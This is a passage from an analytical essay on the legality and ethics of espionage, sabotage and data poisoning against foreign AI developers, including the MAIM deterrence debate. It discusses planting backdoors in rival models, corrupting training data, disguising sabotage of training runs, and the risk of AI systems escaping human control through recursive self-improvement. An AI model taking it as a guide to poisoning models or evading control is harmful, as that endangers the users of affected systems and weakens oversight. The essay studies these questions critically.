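Copying the files is traditional espionage, which most Western governments would find hard to call unlawful without condemning their own agencies. The Chinese company might lose a valuable lead, but its systems would work as before.

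Corn and Jensen have in mind an operation that corrupts the data. The Tallinn Manual's approach leaves it unclear whether a slightly worse model has lost any "functionality". Kurosaki adds that nobody can demonstrate the damage until it appears, possibly months or years later. China might therefore have a good legal claim but be unable to prove it.

Disabling the cluster is easier to condemn as a violation of sovereignty, because the company has lost the use of its equipment. It is unresolved whether non-physical harm can also count as a use of force. Even if it can, a three-week shutdown at one company would probably not qualify, since few physical attacks that counted as force would do so little lasting harm. Shutting down every large cluster in the country would be much more serious.

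Damaging the transformer is the clearest breach of the Charter, and it resembles Austria's example of the power station. It would be a breach even though the Americans were aiming at a company and used software instead of explosives. It could also begin an international armed conflict. Austria considers a conflict to have begun, for example, when a cyberattack brings down a power grid and foreseeably causes many deaths in medical facilities.

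### Data centres in wartime

Once states are fighting, the law of armed conflict lets each side direct attacks only at military objectives, whichever side started the war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the two-part test for a military objective to data centres. First, the site must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, present use or intended future use. Second, destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

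A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would meet this test. The particular site must be in military use or almost certain to be, so it would not qualify merely because its owner has a contract with the armed forces or because engineers once trained a military model there. Attackers who are in doubt must presume the site is civilian.

In a war with China, the United States could attack a data centre that was training a new model for the Chinese air force, but not one training an ordinary chatbot merely because the air force might later find a use for it. American doctrine is broader than most, since it also treats objects that sustain an enemy's capacity to fight as military targets. A lawyer could use it to justify attacking AI companies that supported the war economy, but many other governments and scholars reject the doctrine.

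Large data centres often serve civilian and military customers from the same building. If the military use meets the test for a military objective, the whole building becomes one, but an attack is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to civilian servers inside an indivisible building as part of that harm, while the United States and Israel do not. Both approaches count foreseeable deaths elsewhere, for example if a hospital loses a service that its patients depend on, but not inconvenience, such as trouble with online banking.

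If an enemy AI developer can quickly recover its data from copies at other sites, destroying one building brings less military advantage and so justifies less civilian harm. Backups therefore make the developer harder to attack lawfully.

States also disagree about whether data is a protected "object" under the law. Austria says civilian data is. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought it was not, because data is intangible. If an enemy erased the only copy of a civilian developer's model weights but left every chip working, Austria would treat this as an attack on a civilian object. Under the experts' majority view, the weights themselves would not have that protection. The dispute also affects physical attacks, because if data is an object, an attacker has to weigh its permanent loss as well as the damage to hardware. Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf suffered such a loss.

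Treating data as an object could also make some of it a lawful target. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that military data in a shared data centre is itself a military objective. It also warns that a state might be tempted to strike data centres in neutral countries to cut off its enemy's cloud services, which could widen the war.

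Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are the best-known example of state practice so far. They began on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. UNIDIR calls them the first documented case of deliberate military attacks on such commercial data centres. It counts all three damaged sites as targets, but Just Security leaves open whether Iran aimed at the one in Bahrain.

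Iranian state television said the purpose of the strikes was to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. That is not a lawful reason, because an attacker has to establish a site's role before striking it. Iran gave a better reason after it attacked the Bahrain site on 21 July, saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence, according to CNN's David Goldman in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Amazon shares in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but this does not establish what the Bahrain site was doing, and American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases.

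Vincent Boulanin, who studies military technology at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought one of the first attacks was probably unlawful, saying in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the public record does not show the strikes were lawful. This judgement is safer because outsiders do not know who was using the servers.

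According to Goldman, the United States also attacked an Iranian data centre, and the two countries had attacked at least five by August. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says only that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit one in Tehran in March. SMEX, a digital-rights group, cites civil-society reports of strikes on at least two in Tehran, including one with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A data centre that served the Guard's military operations could be a lawful target, but these reports do not establish whether this one did.

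Iran defended its strikes by citing the data centres' supposed military uses. It did not claim a right to attack them simply to slow an enemy's AI research, so the strikes are a poor precedent for attacks with that aim.

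## Ethical limits

An operation can comply with international law and still be wrong. Even if the United States could lawfully corrupt a Chinese company's training data, the resulting model might harm a patient or a small business that had no part in the dispute. Most philosophers who write about intelligence accept that a state may deceive a hostile spy service to prevent serious harm. Their arguments justify much less of the covert disruption that the wider AI proposals include, because most of the people it would harm have not threatened anyone.

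### Fabre's defence of spying

The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre rejects Immanuel Kant's condemnation of espionage as an "infernal art". In *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, her 2022 book on espionage and counterintelligence, she judges spying by the same principles as any other act that harms people. Everyone normally has a right not to be harmed by others. People can lose some of that protection if they share responsibility for an unjustified threat, or if they have a duty to accept a burden to help someone in need. A state may sometimes override other people's rights too, but only for a much greater good.

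Fabre thinks spying needs a justification because political communities have a right to keep secrets, which their members need for security and self-government. In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, a reply to her critics, Fabre (2024) argues that a state may spy, and sometimes must, but only to prevent violations of fundamental moral rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources that people need to flourish. For that purpose, it may use deception, treason, manipulation and hacking if they are necessary, effective and proportionate. It may not spy to support unjust aggression or for the "naked pursuit of economic interests".

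If officers of a foreign service are stealing a model's weights so they can attack hospital computers, they share responsibility for the threat. On Fabre's view, an American agency may therefore recruit a source among them or feed them false files.

An agency rarely knows everything about a threat, so Fabre also asks what its evidence would justify. It may act on good evidence, even though it could be wrong. This is a demanding condition for operations against AI companies. The widespread belief that China has penetrated the American labs justifies looking for spies in those labs, but it is not evidence against any particular Chinese developer. Fabre's book also does not address sabotage, so using her principles to defend wrecking a training run means extending them to a more harmful act.

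### Bellaby's ladder

In *Intelligence and the just war tradition* (2021), Ross Bellaby, a political theorist at the University of Sheffield, starts from people's "vital interests", which include physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty and privacy. Intelligence work can damage each of these a little or a great deal, so he arranges its methods on a ladder according to how much harm they do.

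Reading a researcher's published papers would be near the bottom of such a ladder, intercepting her messages would be higher, and blackmailing her would be higher still. An agency should start low and climb only if what it learns justifies the next step. More harmful methods require a more serious threat and stricter oversight. Someone with a minor role in a plot may be a fair target for mild surveillance, but not for anything more intrusive unless the agency finds that she is more involved.

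Bellaby adapts six principles from just war theory, the tradition of argument about when and how states may fight. The threat must be sufficient, a legitimate authority must approve the operation, and the agency must honestly intend to use it for its stated purpose. The expected good must outweigh the harm, and the agency must try less harmful methods first and distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else.

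### The trouble with borrowing from war

Seumas Miller (2021), in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, objects that these principles transfer badly from war to intelligence gathering. A state should go to war only as a last resort, but it should gather intelligence first, because it needs information to decide whether to fight, negotiate or do nothing. It also cannot weigh the benefit of learning something before it knows what it will learn.

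Miller imagines an agency that persuades a disaffected terrorist to find out whether his group can build a radiological bomb. He discovers that it cannot, and the group murders him. His death prevents no bombing, but the agency had no other way to learn that the group could not build the bomb.

Scherf (2026), in *Responsible Peacemakers*, calls this reasoning circular because an agency is supposed to spy only on legitimate targets, but often has to spy on people to find out whether they are legitimate. He thinks Bellaby's ladder does not solve the problem, because the agency still needs intelligence to decide whether to climb it. He also doubts that self-defence can justify routine spying on allies or on threats that may never materialise.

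Bellaby replies that intelligence work is a preventive kind of self-defence, and that an agency can use mild methods while it knows little. Fabre avoids part of the difficulty by treating necessity and proportionality as rules that govern any harm to people, in peace or war. Her approach is better for AI because the United States and China are not at war.

The circularity is a much smaller problem for sabotage, because an agency can investigate whether a company is dangerous before corrupting its data. If it finds no good evidence of a serious threat, it has no justification for the damage.

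### Four tests and one planned theft

Suppose a foreign service has bribed an employee of an American lab to copy a model's weights. The agency that discovers the plan could warn the lab, feed the service false files through the employee, or destroy the service's servers.

Just cause requires a harm serious enough to justify the operation. Miller warns against confusing national security with the national interest, since a country might serve its interests by seizing a neighbour's territory. The agency has a just cause if the thieves want the model for attacks on power grids, but probably not if the only likely result of the theft is that an American company loses some customers.

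Necessity requires the least harmful method that would work. In Miller's example, a woman who can save her life by disarming an attacker should not kill him. If the lab can stop the theft by withdrawing the employee's access, destroying servers is unnecessary. Leaving the employee in place as a source would need further justification, because it would put her and the lab at risk.

To judge proportionality, Bellaby weighs every harm against only the benefits connected with the just cause. Economic damage counts against a war, for example, but a boost to the economy doesn't count in its favor. So the agency may count preventing attacks on power grids as a benefit, but not the extra sales American companies would make if a rival fell behind.

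Discrimination concerns who may suffer the harm. The foreign officers running the theft are legitimate targets for deception, unlike their neighbours. But the rule is less strict for deception than for violence. Miller thinks an officer might justifiably trick a terrorist's innocent relative into giving information, but certainly could not deliberately kill her.

Fabre has changed her mind about a similar case, in which an agent joins the household of a guerrilla commander who is planning an attack and has to deceive the commander's family. She had argued that it was permissible for the agent to deceive the family only as a side effect of deceiving the commander. The philosopher Lars Christie persuaded her that it was also permissible to deceive them intentionally, because they might otherwise expose the agent and because the deception might keep them out of danger. She still thinks that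 deceiving innocent people intentionally is usually harder to justify than deceiving them incidentally.

### Recruiting and coercing researchers

A Chinese researcher who secretly works for the CIA betrays colleagues and risks execution. Fabre thinks such treason can be justified, and even obligatory, if it would prevent serious violations of people's rights. The more responsible someone is for the wrong, the more risk she must accept to stop it. An engineer who helps the police use AI to find and imprison dissidents might therefore have a duty to reveal what she knows. Improving a chatbot for a company that competes with an American one does not by itself create such a duty.

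Fabre's view of coercion is more disputable. She imagines an official who is having an affair with another man in a country where homosexuality is a crime. She argues that a foreign service may threaten to expose him if the threat makes him do something he already had a duty to do, although it may be wrong to carry out the threat. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the threat works only because his own government persecutes gay men. She does rule out sending an agent to seduce him, since a person who is deceived about a partner's identity has not validly consented to sex.

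Even if Fabre is right about the official, her argument would rarely justify coercing an AI researcher, because it depends on the victim's duty to prevent a serious wrong, and most AI researchers are doing ordinary technical work. Offering a researcher money is less objectionable than blackmailing them, but the recruiter should be honest about the danger.

Recruiters have sometimes lied to their agents. Scherf recounts how Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, paid an agent for secrets and promised him safe passage abroad, knowing that the CIA would leave the agent behind. The agent died days later. That promise would be hard to justify under any theory discussed here. An agency that could not get a researcher out of China should tell her so before she agrees to help.

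Recruitment can also harm people who never meet a spy. *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* accepts that Fabre's tests can justify encouraging betrayal, but adds the wider effects on society to the assessment. In a laboratory, fear of informers could make colleagues stop sharing results or reporting faults. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) describes this loss of trust as one of the ways sabotage works. A planner might therefore count it as a success, but the ethical assessment has to count it as a harm, particularly if the laboratory becomes worse at finding dangerous flaws in its models.

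### Killing scientists

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, striking nuclear and missile sites, military commanders and nuclear scientists. Israel's prime minister said the operation was meant to roll back a threat to "Israel's very survival" (*Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, Articles of War, 2025). Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that the campaign had killed at least 14 scientists. Israel had killed Iranian nuclear scientists before, sometimes by sending motorcyclists to attach magnetic bombs to their cars.

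In an armed conflict, a scientist who does not belong to the armed forces is normally a civilian. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* starts from the customary rule that generally protects civilians from attack. They lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The International Committee of the Red Cross said in its 2009 guidance that designing weapons does not generally count as direct participation in hostilities. Some of the experts it consulted doubted that this would hold for a person whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War. Articles of War's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* considers Israel's killings of Iranian nuclear scientists. The intelligence on the scientists was secret, so the article assumes that they were important to the rapid development of a nuclear weapon.

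In a harsher judgement, international lawyers called the Israeli campaign illegal in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog and said that it had violated core principles of humanitarian law. In *Brazen Attack on International Law*, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists scientists among the civilians it accuses Israel of deliberately targeting. Because Iran was a party to the conflict, its account carries less weight than the lawyers' petition.

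Whether killing each scientist was justified depends partly on what he was doing. On Fabre's principles, someone who knowingly builds a bomb for an aggressive government shares responsibility for a grave threat, whether or not he wears a uniform. But American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Israel did not publish enough evidence to judge the men individually. Even if a scientist does share responsibility for the threat, it would be wrong to kill him if destroying his equipment would remove the danger.

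The effect of the killings is also uncertain. The ambassador thought they had set the programme back by years, while outside analysts pointed out that Iran had other scientists. According to Iranian state television, a strike on 13 June missed one scientist but killed his 17-year-old son, and another strike killed the father 11 days later. The boy had threatened nobody, so his death counts against the attack even if his father was a legitimate target, and such deaths are easy to foresee in strikes on family homes.

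The case for killing AI researchers would be much weaker. Their methods usually have many peaceful uses, and any harm would depend on later decisions by other people. A researcher may believe, perhaps rightly, that she is making a powerful system safer. Her colleagues could probably continue without her, so killing her might not prevent any harm.

*Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, Gartin's (2023) review for the CIA's journal, quotes Fabre's principle that "we cannot claim a fundamental right that we deny to others." If America could kill Chinese researchers because their work might one day give China a decisive advantage, China could claim the same right to kill the staff of American labs.

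### Harm to the users of a corrupted model

Corrupting an AI model closely resembles an old operation in which the CIA reportedly diluted pesticides sold to countries hostile to the United States. The philosopher Andrew Alexandra discusses the case in Henschke, Miller and colleagues' *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions*. The buyers were probably farmers and businesses, so if the aim was to cause shortages and unrest, the CIA was harming civilians to pressure their government. Alexandra concludes that such operations are illegitimate because those civilians had done nothing to lose their protection.

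Sabotaging an AI model could harm people far beyond the intended target. Chinese companies release many models with open weights, which anyone can download, copy and adapt. Hundreds of Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models by the spring of 2025. Later that year Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. If an American agency damaged such a model before its release, the victims could include Chinese patients and American travellers.

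An agency's reason for corrupting a model affects how hard the corruption is to justify. If the agency makes the model unreliable so that customers will abandon it, the plan depends on those customers having bad experiences. If the agency only wants to waste the developer's time, harm to users is a side effect. That harm would still have to be proportionate, and the agency would have trouble estimating it without knowing who would use the model or for what.

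An agency might instead find a flaw that the developer made by accident and not report it. Fabre discusses a similar difference between two British deceptions during the Second World War. The British let U-boats sink some ships they might have saved, to hide that they had broken German codes. They also misled Germany about where its rockets were landing, so that more fell on south London and fewer on the centre. Fabre thinks redirecting the rockets was harder to justify, because the British helped cause those deaths instead of failing to prevent others. By the same reasoning, planting a flaw in a medical model is worse than not reporting one, though not reporting a flaw that could kill patients would also need a very strong reason.

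Better targeting would reduce harm to bystanders but not eliminate it. In September 2024 thousands of pagers used by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded, in an operation that Rovner and colleagues attribute to Israel. The saboteurs had chosen devices meant for one organisation, but they could not control who was standing nearby. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day near crowds at the victims' funerals. The two attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands.

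Sabotaging a model built only to choose military targets would be easier to defend than sabotaging a general chatbot. But even a military model can misclassify a school as a barracks, and sabotage could make that error more likely. The agency would need good reason to think that the model would fail safely and that nobody would reuse it elsewhere. The agency could hardly have that assurance about a general model with open weights, and it could not recall the copies after release.

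### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Counterintelligence can also wrong people at home. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. It produced some convictions for serious thefts, but it also prosecuted academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a few months later.

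In December 2021 reporters at MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with nearly 150 defendants, almost 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, but some of the rest were awaiting trial and others were abroad, so that figure alone does not show that the unconvicted defendants were innocent. A programme aimed at the Chinese government would probably find many of that government's agents among people with ties to China, so the ethnic imbalance does not prove bias. But the cases fit the programme's stated purpose poorly, because only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

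The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said he had found no evidence of prejudice in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. At a House hearing in June 2026, the senior Democrat said the initiative had unfairly targeted Chinese American professors and scientists, according to Small Wars Journal's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). He also said 38 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States were of Chinese origin. If that is even roughly right, driving them away could harm American labs more than many thefts would.

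In September 2024 the House passed a bill to revive the programme under another name, but the Senate did not take it up. The Stop CCP VISAs Act, which House Republicans introduced in March 2025, would go further by denying student visas to all Chinese nationals. The AI proposals are usually narrower. For example, Arnold proposes security clearances for people working on the most dangerous models, and Feith calls for government help with vetting.

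Supporters of closer vetting can reply that nationality may affect the risk of coercion. At the same hearing, John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said that the Chinese Communist Party exploited people's families in China, business interests and immigration worries to make them cooperate. This concern is reasonable, because a researcher whose parents live in Shanghai may be under pressure that a colleague with no relatives there will never face, however loyal both are.

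An employer needs to know whether a foreign government could put pressure on an employee, and birthplace is only a rough guide to that. An American-born engineer may be exposed through close family in China, and some Chinese-born engineers have no close family left there. Governments other than China's also threaten relatives. Debt or a secret second job can make anyone vulnerable, and Linwei Ding's undisclosed companies were a much better warning sign than his nationality.

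John Yang, a civil rights lawyer who testified at the hearing, wanted policy to rest on "specific, articulable evidence of conduct, not ancestry". That standard suits prosecutions and dismissals, but vetting has to be somewhat broader because it aims to find people at risk before they do anything wrong. A lab could ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about foreign ties and offer confidential help to those whose families face threats. If it restricts someone's access, it should explain why as far as it can and allow an appeal.

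Fabre and Bellaby both give reasons to be cautious about suspecting people because of their group. Fabre objects to AI-assisted mass surveillance mainly because biased technology puts more of the burden on people who are already disadvantaged. Bellaby counts damage to social cohesion among the harms of targeting minorities excessively. Such suspicion could also weaken security, because a Chinese-born researcher who expects it has less reason to report an approach from a foreign spy.

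### Secrecy and consent

Citizens cannot object to an operation they never hear about. Henschke and colleagues see this as a basic problem for liberal democracies, whose agencies lie and manipulate people to protect a system that is supposed to depend on public consent. Voters can approve secret operations in general and set limits on them, but this is weak consent to any particular act.

Some secrets are easier to justify than others. Alexandra points out that a government may hide an operation from one audience while another knows about it. During the Korean War, the American and Soviet governments both knew their pilots were fighting each other but hid it from their publics, apparently to avoid popular pressure to escalate. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese data centre and Beijing found out, continued silence might likewise help prevent a wider conflict. But silence would also protect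 American officials from criticism, so someone else should decide how long it lasts.

Bellaby doubts that the usual overseers are independent enough. He proposes a body of experts, confirmed by the legislature after a public debate, that would examine operations in progress and could publish evidence of wrongdoing without the government's permission. For AI operations, the body could include people able to check an agency's technical claims, which congressional committees find difficult. Governments would be reluctant to let unelected experts publish secrets, and the experts could make dangerous mistakes. A body with full access and a duty to report to Congress would be more realistic, though less independent than Bellaby wants.

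Companies raise a separate problem of consent, because a company's agreement to take part in an operation does not mean that its employees have accepted the risks. Executives might agree to plant false research or alter a product for an intelligence agency without telling most of their staff. Those employees could then face arrest on a trip to China, or spend months on work that their employer knew to be worthless.

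Bellaby argues that people who join a state's security apparatus, or a security-related company, enter "the game" and give up some of their usual protection. The argument applies reasonably well to an intelligence officer and perhaps to a contractor who designs weapons. It is much less plausible for someone who joined an AI lab to improve translation, even if the government later decides the lab is important to national security.

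Fabre compares a wartime commander with a doctor. People in a war can expect commanders to sometimes sacrifice lives to save others. A patient trusts his doctor not to let him die for the sake of research, and a doctor who did would abuse that trust even if the research saved several people. Most AI researchers are more like the patient, because they have not agreed to let their employer use them in a secret conflict.

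An agency could ask for volunteers, tell them the main risks and let them refuse without harm to their careers. This would make leaks more likely and rule out some operations. Purely defensive secrets, such as the location of a decoy file, require less consent because they add little danger for staff.

### Whether the aim matters

How easily a method can be justified depends on its purpose. Protecting a lab against theft is usually the easiest purpose to defend, because the operation can target the people responsible. Deceiving an intelligence officer who is stealing model weights harms him mainly by frustrating his plan. But preventing theft does not justify hindering a Chinese company's own research.

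Commercial advantage is a much weaker reason for spying. Fabre allows economic espionage when it protects people's basic rights. For example, a poor country might spy on a drug company that charges extortionate prices for life-saving medicines, to negotiate a fair deal. But she would not allow a government to steal trade secrets just to make its own companies richer.

Bellaby (2023), in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, thinks even Fabre is too permissive. A company that loses business because of stolen secrets may lay off workers and stop paying suppliers, who may then have to lay off workers too. Few of these people have done anything to make themselves legitimate targets. The argument is stronger against sabotage, which can damage the company directly even if no competitor learns anything.

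Bellaby (2024), in *An Ethical Framework for Economic Intelligence*, accepts some spying to inform political leaders, including during trade negotiations, when it does little harm beyond the loss of privacy. He rejects covert action that works by destabilizing another country's economy, because it harms too many innocent people. Secretly measuring China's AI progress could therefore be acceptable even if slowing its whole AI industry would not be.

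Preventing a catastrophe could justify far more. If a project were likely to kill millions of people, delaying it might be worth serious harm to its owners and even some harm to bystanders. Fabre's principles allow this because a much greater good can override people's rights. But the agency would need more than a vague fear of superintelligence. It would need evidence that this project was dangerous and that the operation would reduce the danger rather than just move the work to another company.

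A government that sabotaged a Chinese lab to stop an AI system from escaping human control would have to apply the same standard at home, because such a system could kill people in every country, whoever had built it. If the government encouraged similar work in California, it would have to explain why the American project was safer. It might point to better testing or stronger controls, but the project's nationality would not itself make it safer.

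A government may have all three aims at once. The delay that Harris and Harris want for safety's sake would also help American companies keep their lead. One can test the motive by asking whether officials would still want the operation if those companies gained nothing from it.

### Where the rival theories agree

Fabre, Bellaby, Miller and Alexandra start from different places, but they broadly accept several limits on the operations in the AI proposals:

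- The government needs a serious threat to people's rights or security, and competition from a successful foreign company is not one by itself.
- It should not do more harm than it needs to, so better security at a lab comes before sabotage abroad if it would stop the same threat.
- It may not injure civilians as a way of putting pressure on their government or on the company that supplies them.
- The people who plan an operation should not be the only ones who judge it.

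Ethicists disagree about how much weight to give harm to foreigners. Bellaby counts harm to innocent people equally whatever their nationality, and Fabre thinks states have duties to protect people everywhere. Miller agrees that foreigners have rights, but thinks a government's special duties to its own citizens may justify looser rules for intelligence work abroad. His argument concerns gathering information, where the usual harm is a loss of privacy, so it does not easily extend to corrupting a model that foreign hospitals use.

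Scherf argues that individual intelligence officers make the daily moral decisions, and that agencies should give them more room to exercise their own judgement. His argument implies that officers bear a responsibility no institution can take over. An officer who learned that a corrupted model had reached a hospital would have a duty to raise the alarm, even if the president had authorised the operation, and her agency should give her a safe way to do it.

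## Whether disruption is necessary and what it could provoke

Covert disruption would harm bystanders, so its advocates have to show that the United States needs it. Harris and Harris come closest to making that case in full. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. The first country to build and control superintelligence may gain a lasting advantage over all the others.
2. China is close to building it, or can steal enough to get close.
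3. American labs cannot keep China out by defence alone.
4. Secret disruption would delay China for long enough to matter.
5. China's response would do less harm than the disruption prevented.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. That might still justify action against a large enough danger. But the action could itself lead to a war between nuclear powers, and an advocate has to weigh even a small chance of that too.

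Harris and Harris think a longer lead keeps a superweapon away from the Chinese government and prevents Xi Jinping from holding unchecked power over one. It also gives American researchers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence, which they may need because the dozen current and former lab researchers behind this part of the Gladstone report typically put the chance of losing control at between 10 and 80 per cent.

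One reply to fears of escalation is that an American company approaching superintelligence would provoke China anyway. This is a fair criticism of the present course, but it does not show that disruption would lower the risk. The government might also reduce that risk by securing the labs or slowing the company down.

### Whether the first to superintelligence would dominate

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons, perhaps because it could find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or had built an impenetrable missile defence.

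They think a lead could grow that large through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Suppose a rival begins its own recursion six months after the leader. By then the leader has made five years' worth of ordinary progress. But the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar, so the leader has to use its advantage quickly or stop the rival from following.

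Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such a process are arguably visible already, given how much AI companies rely on coding agents. But faster research alone would not eliminate an opponent's nuclear weapons. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against a superintelligence. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and similarly doubts that an early superintelligence could find and disable every warhead. The country attacked might have dozens left to fire back.

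A country also has an advantage only while it controls the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that very fast recursive self-improvement makes losing control more likely, and that no country would dominate if that happened.

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises another possibility: AGI might mainly give destructive power to many more actors. Delaying one government would then do little about the terrorists and smaller states that had gained this power. A lasting national advantage is plausible enough for a government to plan for, but too uncertain to assume.

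### How close China is

China could get close to superintelligence through its own research or through theft. Theft is a reason to act against spies, so the case for disrupting Chinese research depends on how well China could keep up without stealing.

The evidence on China's own progress is mixed. Harris and Harris point to a Chinese investment plan for AI infrastructure worth about $275 billion after adjusting for local prices, and to reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. But China is very short of advanced chips, and its government may not be trying to win a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and that many of the best models were free to download. They would expect none of this in a real race. In October 2026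 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

American sabotage might change China's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it persuades the other side that it must race too. A government that caught a rival sabotaging its AI programme would have even more reason to think it must race.

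### Whether the failure of defence justifies offence

American labs could protect themselves much better than they do, though they probably could not keep out a determined state indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that security against a superpower is implausible, but their conclusion differs from that of Harris and Harris. They would defend the labs against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders without trying to shut China out completely. Trying to do so could take years, might alarm Beijing, and could drive away researchers the companies need, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Someone can therefore believe that defence will fail without wanting to disrupt Chinese research.

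If no lab can withstand a state's hackers and spies, American operators can get into Chinese labs, but Chinese operators can also do the same in reply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI might become good enough at fixing flaws to make large projects resistant to attack. That would make American labs easier to protect and Chinese ones harder to disrupt. The case for disruption would be strongest if Chinese labs stayed vulnerable while American ones became secure, but Harris and Harris do not explain why the two would differ in this way.

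### What extra time would be worth

A covert attack on a well-run AI programme would usually delay it by days or weeks. Whether such a short delay matters depends on how the leader uses it. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and its researchers need a year to learn how to control the next generation of systems. An operation that delays China by a month extends the lead to nine months, which is three months too short. The Americans still have to choose between stopping and pressing on with the problem unsolved. If China retaliates with an attack that delays American labs by two months, the lead falls to seven.

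Harris and Harris want their project to be able to halt if control looks too difficult. They also admit that if America came very close to superintelligence without the tools to control it, pushing forward could create more problems than it solved. A longer lead would therefore be most useful to a government willing to stop its own developers. Without that commitment, a lab might use the extra month to build a more capable model.

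Delaying only China has one advantage over a joint pause. Some researchers think the only way to learn to control powerful AI is to study systems that are almost as powerful, and American researchers could keep doing this while China waited.

Some methods of delay might increase the danger, however. Harris and Harris concede that planting backdoors in Chinese models could trigger "dangerous loss of control behaviors and runaway escalation", although they think it might prove necessary. An operation meant to weaken a model could instead make it less predictable, and a developer unaware of the tampering might still connect the model to important systems. Cutting off a data centre's power does not carry this particular risk. Corrupting an AI system is therefore a poor way to stop it from escaping human control.

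### How MAIM differs from covert delay

The MAIM paper starts from the same fear of a strategic monopoly but does not favour an overwhelming American lead. It expects any government that tries to get far ahead, including the American one, to suffer sabotage. It argues that a crash programme to build superintelligence in the American desert would be easy to see by satellite, would invite attack and would typically lead to extreme escalation. Under MAIM both countries would remain vulnerable, as they already are to each other's nuclear missiles. Harris and Harris mention MAIM as a possible result of the race, but the project they propose is the kind of bid that MAIM is supposed to deter.

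Deterrence also requires more openness than covert delay. To deter China, the United States has to convince Chinese leaders that it can and would attack a dangerous project, so it has to tell them roughly what would provoke an attack. Covert delay instead depends on hiding US actions for as long as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs, noting that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise sabotage.

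A government could combine a public threat with attacks it denied. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can trace the attack. That risk can deter only a developer who knows that sabotage is a serious possibility.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a formula to explain why the nuclear comparison may fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a government that is thinking of striking first with nuclear weapons. With probability π the strike disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and causes damage D. The government pays a cost I in either case. The strike is worth making only if the prize is greater than

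V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth about 12 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, 102 at 50 per cent, and 910 at 10 per cent. A country is therefore safer if its weapons can survive an attack, and safer still if they are very destructive.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser cannot retaliate effectively against a winner that controls its superintelligence, and it also suffers if the winner loses control. Waiting is therefore dangerous, which gives each side a reason to race.

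Under MAIM, states would try to supply the missing threat by attacking before anyone has won. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, not to nuclear retaliation. Attacking early makes up for the lack of a second strike, but it makes the timing of the attack much more important.

### The main objections to MAIM

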